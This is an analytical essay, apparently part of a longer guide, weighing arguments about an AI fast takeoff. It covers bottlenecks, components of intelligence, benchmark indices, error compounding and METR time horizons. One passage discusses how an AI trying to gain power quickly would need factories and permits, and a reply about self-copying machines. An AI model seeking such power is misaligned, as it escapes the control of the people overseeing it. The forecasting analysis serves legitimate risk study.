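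Thorstad also argues that the chip figures show recalcitrance rising, contrary to Bostrom's worked example, which assumes that it falls as AI improves. However, the 18-fold rise is in the effort needed for each doubling, while Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each added unit. Chips became about three million times more powerful over those doublings, so a doubling at the end added about three million times as many units as one at the start. The effort needed for each added unit of computing power therefore fell more than 100,000-fold. Thorstad can still be right about intelligence, but only if it grows much more slowly than computing power, which is a separate objection.

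Research may have much worse returns in other fields than in chips. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier guide from the same reading group, one participant estimated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists rose by about as much, so the extra scientists seemed to have added almost nothing to the rate of advances. If AI research were like this, a laboratory would gain very little from a hundred thousand artificial researchers.

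The participants disagreed about the reason. A physicist blamed the shortage of easy discoveries. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were simple enough for many laboratories to do, but within a few years a publishable result required a stack of several materials that was extremely difficult to make. The participant who made the estimate thought that scientists have too little time to read one another's work, so most results go unnoticed. The disagreement matters because artificial researchers could read everything but would find the remaining experiments just as hard as people do, at least at first.

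### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad next objects that self-improvement will run into bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instant and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole computation becomes only ten times faster. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* adds that getting the parts of an AI to work well together takes many trial-and-error experiments, and that some computations cannot be divided among many computers.

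A tenfold limit on the speedup rules out a takeoff in which ten years of progress happen in an afternoon, but it still allows them to happen in one year. Researchers can also work around a bottleneck, for example by choosing methods that rely less on the slow part. A bottleneck stops progress completely only if nobody can speed it up, avoid it or replace it.

Physical limits are harder to avoid. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the width of an atom, and that packing them more densely makes chips overheat. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect slower hardware progress, but weaker reasons to doubt a software intelligence explosion, which would use existing chips. They also don't show that the limit is near human level. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's estimate that computer components are already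 ten million times faster than neurons.

### How much better computers improve intelligence

The number of transistors in a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad remarks that if intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which few people would accept. He also cites a study of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, which found that performance in each improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. If intelligence follows the same pattern, its exponential growth would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

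This is probably Thorstad's most serious objection, but it depends heavily on the choice of scale, as with Elo ratings in chess. He invites his opponents to suggest a better measure of intelligence that does grow exponentially. Time horizons are a natural candidate because they are measured in hours of human work, so a doubling has a clear meaning.

The objection is also about computing power, while much of the case for a fast takeoff is about better algorithms and more research effort. Even if doubling the number of chips makes each artificial researcher only slightly cleverer, it could still double the number of researchers. Whether that is enough for a fast takeoff depends on how well many average researchers can replace a few brilliant ones.

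### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in the 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence always depends on the body, environment and culture in which a mind develops. A human brain in an octopus's body might not even survive, and a child who grows up without other people does not become a capable adult. Most of what people can do comes from language, books, tools and institutions that earlier generations built. A better brain alone would therefore achieve little, because the civilisation around it would limit what it could do. Hanson raises a similar doubt when he remarks that "intelligence" in these arguments means little more than a general "betterness".

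Chollet is right that a brilliant mind on a desert island would not build a computer, but an AI in a laboratory can use nearly everything that people have written, as well as their software and computers. Some of its surroundings would improve as quickly as it did, because it could write its own tools and work with thousands of copies of itself. His argument is stronger for abilities that depend on the physical world or on people's trust, because an AI cannot improve those just by writing software.

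### Why organisations have not exploded

Chollet also observes that self-improving systems already exist. Science produces better instruments, which help scientists do more science, but scientific progress has not exploded. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* makes the same argument about companies and governments. No single person could design a modern airliner, but a large manufacturer can. If anything more capable than a person can design something more capable than itself, such organisations should have begun an intelligence explosion long ago.

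Companies do improve themselves to some extent. Software companies build tools that they use to write their own programs, and consulting firms help other companies work better. But the gains are small and soon run out. This is a sound objection to Good's original argument, because it shows that being more capable than any one person is not enough for an intelligence explosion, and that the returns on each improvement also have to be high.

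One possible reply is that organisations are not superintelligent in the relevant way. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, they come closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, but he reserves that term for systems much more powerful than any existing group. Organisations are also slow. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, an employee of the American chain Target can react at once when someone steals chewing gum, but the company may have spent months or years working out the procedures the employee follows.

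The more important difference is that an AI company could edit its artificial researchers, make them think ten times faster or copy the best one a thousand times overnight. An ordinary company can reorganise its staff but can't change or copy their brains, so its improvements leave its main source of intelligence almost unchanged. The AI company would still need managers, priorities and ways to check results, so some of the problems that slow organisations down would remain.

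### Capability and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt a fast takeoff because people and organisations are usually slow to adopt new technology. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to change their buildings and how they organised work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and laws require caution. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity is normal, and do not mean that its effects will be small.

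*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* similarly argues that an AI trying to gain power quickly would need factories, energy, raw materials and permits, most of which it could not build or obtain in a few days. In the comments, a reader replied that tiny self-copying machines could spread in hours without any permits. Another reader then calculated that a million nuclear weapons would take more uranium than the water of the Mediterranean contains.

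Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that ordinary life will change within weeks. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly AI itself can improve, because an AI company can use its own systems for research long before hospitals or banks adopt them. Adoption still affects AI progress, since companies learn from their customers which mistakes their systems make, and sales help pay for the next model.

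Slow adoption is also why Yudkowsky expects economic output to give no warning of a takeoff. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* suggested watching share prices instead, since investors might react to AI's potential before the technology affects output.

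## The proposal to assess intelligence component by component

Many arguments for and against a fast takeoff concern how quickly intelligence as a whole will improve. In October 2014, a participant in an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggested dividing intelligence into parts and asking how quickly each could improve. This was a suggestion in a comment thread rather than a worked-out method.

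### The 2014 discussion

The group was discussing Bostrom's chapter on three forms of superintelligence, which Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks they can divide among themselves. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

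Bostrom thinks that each form could eventually create the others, so all three would end up able to do the same things. Grace prefers to treat them as ways for one system to get better, just as a baker can improve by baking cakes faster, baking more of them or baking better ones. How much each improvement helps depends on the task. Someone who thinks ten times faster could find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would save much less. Grace found it hard to say what ten times the quality would mean.

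One participant asked whether quality is really different from speed. A person with enough paper and patience could carry out the steps of any computer program, so in principle people can already compute anything that a superintelligence can, only far more slowly. Another participant answered that steady gains in speed shorten every task steadily, while steady gains in quality can suddenly reduce the time that some tasks take, so that a system can do tasks it could not do before in any practical time.

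The participant gave the example of splitting a network of 100 computers into two groups so that as many cables as possible run between the groups. Suppose the answer must be within 15% of the best one. If the available program guarantees only an answer within 16%, the only way to be certain may be to check the possible splits one by one. A computer that checks a billion splits a second would need about 20 trillion years, and one 10% faster would still need about 18 trillion. But a slightly better program, one that guarantees an answer within 14%, could solve the problem almost immediately.

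The participant thought this distinction mattered a great deal for judging a fast takeoff, and wondered how much progress in machine learning was progress in quality. Some of it might be due to speed instead. If a good method takes too long to run, researchers use a worse one. When computers get faster, they switch to the good method and get better results without a new idea.

Someone else replied that it should be possible to show that a fast takeoff is plausible, but only by examining the individual components of intelligence in depth. This person also doubted that speed and quality are easy to separate. For example, an algorithm that searches through possible designs ten times faster may look like a better designer. A cleverly planned drug trial looks like an improvement in quality, but an ordinary trial with more patients can be just as reliable.

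Later in the discussion, this person named two components. The first was error rates, because people make too many slips to follow a very long procedure. The second was design, which meant working out what procedure to follow. A designer has to decide on a goal, think of alternatives, search through them with whatever shortcuts are available, and then test the result and try again. Another participant had already illustrated why this matters with the example of a monkey that owned an unimaginably fast computer. The monkey might know that it wanted unlimited bananas, but it would have no idea what program to run.

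The commenter gave neither a full list of components nor a way to measure them, and asked the others for help with the details. It is also hard to know where to stop dividing intelligence into components. Design, for example, includes search and testing, which could each count as a component.

A bigger problem with using the method only to support a fast takeoff is that even if nine out of ten components could improve a thousandfold within a week, the tenth could still be a bottleneck. So someone who wants to show that a fast takeoff is plausible has to look at the slow components too, and might end up convinced that it isn't.

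### Two later lists of components

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten abilities, each worth 10 points. These come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to correlate. The table gives the scores of two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

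| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in about two years, but individual abilities changed by very different amounts. On-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rose from zero to 7 points. Long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, stayed at zero. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 on the speed tests, and often took a long time to answer when it reasoned at length.

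Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. They note that an AI could score 90 in total and still be badly impaired if it scored zero on memory storage, so they recommend looking at all ten scores rather than the sum. The published scores are now out of date. In August 2026 the project's website still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Google DeepMind researchers have a different list. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide intelligence into ten "faculties". Eight of these are basic:

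- perception
- generation, which includes producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The last two faculties on the list, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues propose to test an AI on every faculty, using private questions that it cannot have seen in training. They would then give the same tests to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these adults the AI outperforms on each faculty.

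Their paper includes profiles only for imaginary systems. Good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition were still scarce, so Google launched a public contest to create more. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the contest in a blog post, *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

The lists overlap, but they divide intelligence differently. Hendrycks and colleagues count knowledge as a separate ability, whereas Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind treat it as part of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues also include speed among their ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and would instead measure it alongside every faculty. Kaj Sotala needed only two components, simulation and pattern recognition, to discuss how AI could surpass human experts. There is probably no single correct list,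 and the best one depends on what someone wants to find out.

Both groups wanted to find out how close AI is to human ability, not to forecast a takeoff. Their scales end at roughly human level, which is where a takeoff starts. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a far better model would get the same score. Similarly, in the DeepMind profiles, an AI that narrowly beats everyone in the sample and one that is a thousand times better would both be rated as outperforming 100% of people.

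The lists also give weight to abilities that matter little for a software intelligence explosion. Auditory processing is worth as many points as reasoning in *A Definition of AGI*, but a deaf person can be an excellent AI researcher. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. They separately define "Recursive AI" as AI that can do all of AI research and development without human help, and note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. An AI that does poorly on auditory and visual tasks might therefore start an intelligence explosion with a total score well below 100.

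Neither list shows how much a weakness in one component would hold back practical work. Burnell and colleagues have theoretical reasons to expect each faculty to matter. For example, an AI that plans badly should struggle with long projects. But they say researchers still need to demonstrate these links.

An AI can often work around a weakness. A model with poor recall can look facts up online, and one with no long-term memory can reread the relevant documents at the start of each task. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make AI seem more general than it is. They expect rereading to take too much computation and become too unreliable when a task builds on weeks of experience. For forecasting takeoff, though, a workaround that gets the research done is nearly as good as the missing ability. A component with a score of zero is a bottleneck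 only if the AI needs it and has no adequate substitute.

### Whether intelligence comes apart

Assessing components separately only makes sense if they can improve at least partly independently. The uneven scores in *A Definition of AGI* suggest that they can. GPT-5 gained 7 points in reasoning but none in memory storage, which we would not expect if intelligence were a single quantity.

Hanson has argued against a fast takeoff because intelligence has many parts. In 2011 he asked readers to imagine someone who discovers a general theory of "betterness" and uses it to become healthier, richer, better organised and better at developing the theory. After a few rounds, this person can start a better business, win elections or build a better army, and soon rules the world. Nobody worries about a betterness explosion, he argued, because there is no reason to think one theory could improve such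 different things.

Hanson thinks a powerful general theory of intelligence is about as unlikely. When people call a machine or a company intelligent, they mean that it has a great many useful abilities, and there is usually no quick way to improve them all. He allows one exception, when something is holding back many abilities at once. Removing it can improve them all, as when a heavily drugged person sobers up. In an earlier essay he compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got thousands of details right, and argued that discovering a theory of cities could not suddenly make New York ten times better.

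Some of Hanson's readers found the comparison unfair because a better cup of tea and a better car have nothing in common except that people prefer them, whereas many mental abilities could depend on the same underlying mechanism. Another reader argued that improving an artificial mind would not require a theory. Engineers could use trial and error, as evolution did, but without waiting a generation for each trial. They could add some artificial neurons, check whether the mind now ran mazes better, and keep the change if it did.

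The development of language models since then has weakened Hanson's argument. Developers found that training a larger model on more text usually made it better at translation, programming and history questions at the same time, so they did not have to improve each skill separately. Hanson was right that this would take a lot of work, since each new generation of models needed far more computation than the last. But developers found a general way to improve a wide range of abilities without a general theory of intelligence.

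Test results show the same pattern. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general factor contributes to performance on all of them. AI models that do well on one benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, also tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes a study by Ilić and Gignac, who compared 591 language models on twelve tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

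Statisticians can take this further with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that would explain the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that one general factor accounts for about 66% of the variation between models in the Ilić and Gignac data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, though for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

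These studies show that a model's overall level is a good predictor of its score on a typical benchmark. That is a problem for forecasting each component in isolation. If one change in training improves reasoning, knowledge and programming together, separate forecasts would miss the main reason all three are rising.

But high correlations do not mean the components are inseparable. Among children aged four to twelve, shoe size and reading ability are closely correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so their scores would rise together even if the underlying abilities were distinct. Ilić and Gignac found that their general factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with the usual measure of model size, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training).

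Researchers can find out whether a component can improve by itself only by changing it and seeing what happens to the rest. Most people, for example, can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and those who can repeat more tend to do slightly better on other mental tests. With enough practice, memory athletes learn to repeat hundreds, but this does not make them geniuses. Similarly, developers can give an AI a search engine, which makes its factual answers more accurate but doesn't improve its geometry.

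The choice of tests also makes AI look more uniform than it is. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* warns that the strong general factor it found is partly due to many popular benchmarks measuring the same thing. Most of them are sets of questions with short, checkable answers, and they leave out abilities such as learning from last week's work. Two models with enormously different exam results can both score zero on that ability. There are exceptions even among popular benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge.

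The components of AI are partly linked. Larger models and better training have raised many abilities together, and a fast takeoff could begin with another improvement of this kind. But some abilities have lagged behind the rest for years, and an average over many benchmarks would hide the one that is holding up AI research.

### How an index of general capability works

The research organisation Epoch AI uses the fact that benchmark scores rise together to give each AI model a single number for general capability, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index draws on results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's documentation, and is meant to compare models that have never taken the same test. GPT-5 would get nearly full marks on many tests from 2020, and a model from 2020 would get almost nothing on the tests given to GPT-5, so no single benchmark can cover the period between them.

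The index assumes that a model's score depends on how its capability compares with the difficulty of the benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a is 1, a model should score 27% when its capability is one unit below the difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, 73% when it is one unit above, and 88% when it is two units above. The graph of score against capability is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

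Nobody knows C, D or a in advance, so a computer program searches for the values that best fit all the known results at once. If an old model has taken only an easy test and a new model only a hard one, the program can compare them through a third model that has taken both. It uses the third model's two scores to estimate how much harder the second test is, and from that, how far apart the old and new models are. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score.

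The scores from this calculation have no natural unit, so Epoch AI stretches and shifts them to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. An earlier version of the scale had GPT-5 at 2.7. A model that scores 150 is therefore not 15% more intelligent than one that scores 130, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The index also has no maximum score, unlike the one in *A Definition of AGI*.

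Temperature scales at least have equal steps, and Epoch AI intends the same for its index, so that a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. However, the size of a step depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumed. If someone stretched the upper part of the scale and redrew the curve for each benchmark to match, the new version would predict exactly the same test results. We can therefore use the results to rank the models, but we cannot measure the gaps between them without assuming a curve.

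As with Elo ratings in chess, the choice of scale affects whether progress looks explosive. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and the models score 130, 140 and 150 on the index. A graph of their scores is a straight line. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If the first model could manage one-hour tasks, the second would therefore manage tasks of about four hours and the third about sixteen. Measured by time horizon, the same three models show exponential growth.

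An intelligence explosion could therefore appear as a straight line on the index, and a steep line does not show that one has begun. Epoch AI calls the absolute slope meaningless but argues that a change in slope shows progress speeding up or slowing down. This is partly right, because changing the units cannot make a straight line curve, but stretching one end of the scale more than the other can. A sharp bend is stronger evidence of a change in the rate of progress, since no smooth stretching of the scale would remove it.

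Even a sharp bend in the index may come from the tests rather than the models. Suppose AI companies start to concentrate on programming, and researchers respond by writing dozens of difficult programming benchmarks. The index would then depend more on programming, which the newest models do best, so it could rise faster even if progress in everything else had slowed.

The index can also miss a component that matters. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores even if they are very capable in their own field. An AI that was brilliant at designing training methods but poor at everything else might look unremarkable, even though it could start a software intelligence explosion. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 might do as well in mathematics as would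 be expected of a model with a score of 160. These indices are a small step towards assessing components separately, but they use the same arbitrary scale.

### Four questions about any component

To apply the 2014 suggestion, a forecaster needs a way to decide which components matter for a takeoff. Four questions cover most of what they would need to know.

1. How can people measure it? A good measure has a unit that means something outside the test, such as hours of work or mistakes per thousand steps. It should also continue well beyond human level, because a takeoff would happen there. Without such a measure, two people can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether progress is explosive.

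2. What improves it? Some components get better when a company buys more chips, and others need new data, a better algorithm or practice in the real world. The answer shows which resources could run out. It also shows whether AI could do the improving itself or would have to wait for people and factories.

3. How quickly could that happen? What matters is the time from one improvement to the next, including any training and testing in between, and how many improvements remain before the component reaches a limit.

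4. Does improving it help to build better AI? If it does, the gain can speed up the next round of improvement. If it doesn't, the component may still make AI more useful or more dangerous, but it cannot drive an intelligence explosion.

Speech recognition is a simple case. Researchers can measure it by counting the words a model gets wrong in a recording. It improves with more recordings and better training, and progress can be fast. OpenAI's models went from no points for it in 2023 to full marks in 2025. But it can't improve beyond a transcript with no errors, and AI researchers can do nearly all their work in writing, so speech recognition could suddenly become perfect without bringing a fast takeoff closer.

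The fourth question is harder to answer for components that AI research does use, because the value of improving one depends on the state of the others. If an AI already spends nearly all of a project waiting for experiments to finish, writing code faster will barely speed up the project until the experiments become shorter or fewer.

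## Speed, search and error rates

Speed is the easiest component to improve by spending money, because a company can buy more or faster chips without a new idea. Extra computing power can also make an AI more thorough and accurate by letting it search more possibilities and check its work more often. How much this helps depends on the problem.

### Faster ways to search

The 2014 discussion used the example of a search that goes from taking n² steps to taking n log n, where n is the number of items. Suppose someone is looking for duplicates in a list of a million records. Comparing every record with every other takes on the order of a trillion steps (n²). Sorting the list puts any duplicates next to each other and takes only about 20 million steps (n log n), which makes it about 50,000 times faster. On a computer that does a billion steps a second, the time falls from 17 minutes to a fiftieth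 of a second.

The gap grows with the length of the list. With a billion records, the same computer would need 32 years to compare every pair and 30 seconds to sort the list. Faster search of this kind can be mistaken for better design. An engineering program that became 50,000 times faster could consider five million designs in the time it used to spend on a hundred.

A gain this large cannot happen many times. Any program that looks for duplicates has to read each of the million records at least once, which takes a million steps, so no method can be more than 20 times faster than sorting.

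Faster hardware helps much less when a program has to try every combination, as in the 2014 example of splitting a network into two groups. Each computer added to the network doubles the number of possible splits, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more computers. When comparing every pair of records in a list, the same machine could handle a list 32 times as long.

A better algorithm can also make almost no practical difference. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a faster way to solve the 3SUM problem, which is to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Decades of research had only slightly improved on it, and a standard hypothesis was that nobody could lower the exponent. Anthropic's model Claude discovered an algorithm that does, and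 Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The new method takes about n^1.9992 steps.

For a list of a billion numbers, the lower exponent reduces the number of steps by 1.6%. That figure excludes any extra work the new method does at every step, which could easily cancel the saving. Halving the number of steps would require a list of more than 10^376 numbers, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

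The result still matters a great deal in theory because computer scientists had already proved that a faster method for problems of this kind would also speed up many others. Someone may also now find a version that saves more. But the result shows that counting an AI's discoveries is a poor way to judge how quickly it could improve itself, since an AI could refute many famous hypotheses without making its own training any faster.

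### Accuracy from repetition

An AI with time to spare can answer the same question more than once. Suppose it gets yes-or-no questions wrong 20% of the time, and its errors are independent. If it answers three times and the user takes the majority answer, that answer is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If an AI gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time, taking the majority of three independent answers reduces the error rate to 10.4%. With five answers it falls to 5.8%, and with eleven to 1.2%. An AI that ran eleven times faster could therefore become much more accurate without learning anything. But voting only helps if the AI is right more often than it is wrong. If each answer has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

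Repetition helps far more when someone can check the answers. If an AI solves a hard problem only one time in five, the correct answer would almost always lose a vote, but ten independent tries give the AI an 89% chance of solving the problem at least once. A program that can recognise the correct answer can then discard the others. Mathematics suits this approach because software can check a formal proof step by step. Claude used one such program, Lean, to verify the main results on 3SUM. A laboratory may have to wait months to learn whether it chose a good research direction, and running the AI ten more times can't check that choice.

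Real errors are also far from independent. The research organisation METR runs each AI model several times on every test task. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, ten tries would solve practically every task, but with GPT-5's pattern they would solve only about two-thirds.

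*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened about 60% of the time. Repetition can remove random slips, but an AI that lacks the necessary knowledge, or misunderstands a task in the same way each time, will keep failing.

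### How errors compound

Small error rates become large ones over a long task. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

This can make a modest improvement look like a sudden one. The AI with 99% reliability per step has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finishing a task of 1,000 steps. At 99.9% the chance is 37%, and at 99.99% it is about 90%. People who had tried the first version might reasonably have concluded that the task was beyond it. But the length of task that the AI completes half the time has grown steadily, becoming ten times longer with each tenfold cut in the error rate, from 69 steps to 693 and then to 6,931.

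An AI can also complete longer tasks by catching its mistakes. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and it can complete tasks ten times as long. Catching mistakes may be easier than avoiding them, particularly in programming, where a failed test often shows that something is wrong.

### A half-life for AI agents

If long tasks fail because of many small, independent risks, success rates should fall with length in a predictable way. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI has a constant chance of failing for each minute of work that the task would take a person. Its success rate then depends only on the length of the task, t, and its 50% time horizon, h:

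success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the time horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an AI that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. The formula also predicts that the 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time, is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

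METR's measurements of three Anthropic models give smaller ratios than this.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Just over 1 hour | About 0.1 |

Ord considered the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough to the prediction, given the noisy data. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than about three times. The results for Opus 4.5 are much further from the prediction. Its 50% horizon was a record, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

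Some of this gap comes from how METR fits its curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the usual curve assumes near-certain success on very short tasks. Models sometimes fail these tasks, which flattens the fitted curve, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% one. As a test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

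Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Together, the largest of these changes would triple the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 and bring it close to Ord's prediction. In March 2026, METR also corrected a separate mistake that had made the gap look larger in the older figures for Opus 4.5.

The horizons are very uncertain. METR's range for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR had only about 230 tasks at the time, none longer than 30 hours, and its estimates of how long people need for them are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in these estimates could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but would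 hardly change how quickly horizons double.

METR has since moved to harder tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. On METR's earlier tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had reached an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, according to the essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

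Reliability is much lower in everyday work at AI companies. The same essay uses company data to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Researchers' requests often lack the complete instructions and definite test of success that METR's tasks have.

### Why success falls more slowly on long tasks

A constant failure rate also does not explain OpenAI's figures. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks twice as long, they completed 35%, while Ord's formula predicts 21%.

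Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. In the new analysis that persuaded him, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a formula that has one more parameter, k:

success rate = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the overall scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as a task goes on. The value of k was about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a person would do better than an AI with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

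In METR's original data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would have a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding on a twelve-hour task, which is eight times as long. (Ord's 2025 essay gives 6.25%, which seems to be a slip.) They actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. This may be because people are better at noticing and repairing earlier mistakes, though it may also be because the data combine people of different abilities.

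A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. If an AI had a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task but only a 10% chance for a hard one, and half of all tasks were easy, it would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its hourly failure rate would stay constant within each task, but would seem to fall because nearly all the longer tasks it completed would be easy ones.

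Zhao proves that curves like METR's are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The curves are even compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information, and in METR's older data they suggest a rising rate for five leading models. That conclusion depends on assumptions that we cannot verify from the data, and in the newer data it changes with how METR obtained the human completion times.

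Whether a fast takeoff is plausible depends a lot on why AIs fail at long tasks. If the cause is mostly random slips, better checking could quickly make much longer tasks possible. But if a task requires a skill that the AI lacks, the AI has to learn that skill first. GPT-5 never solved a third of the tasks, which suggests that missing skills, and not only compounding errors, explain much of the failure.

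The tasks an AI can complete with very high reliability are probably much shorter than those it can complete half the time. For an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon would be less than 40 seconds. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", because Hamilton's formula and METR's curve fit the data about equally well but give answers that differ by a factor of 20.

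Raising that 99% horizon to 12 hours would take about six doublings if the failure rate is constant and ten if k is 0.6. Even if horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026, this would take roughly two to three years. A laboratory that can detect failures with little effort does not have to wait for the longer horizon, because it can discard bad results and try again.

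### Guessing

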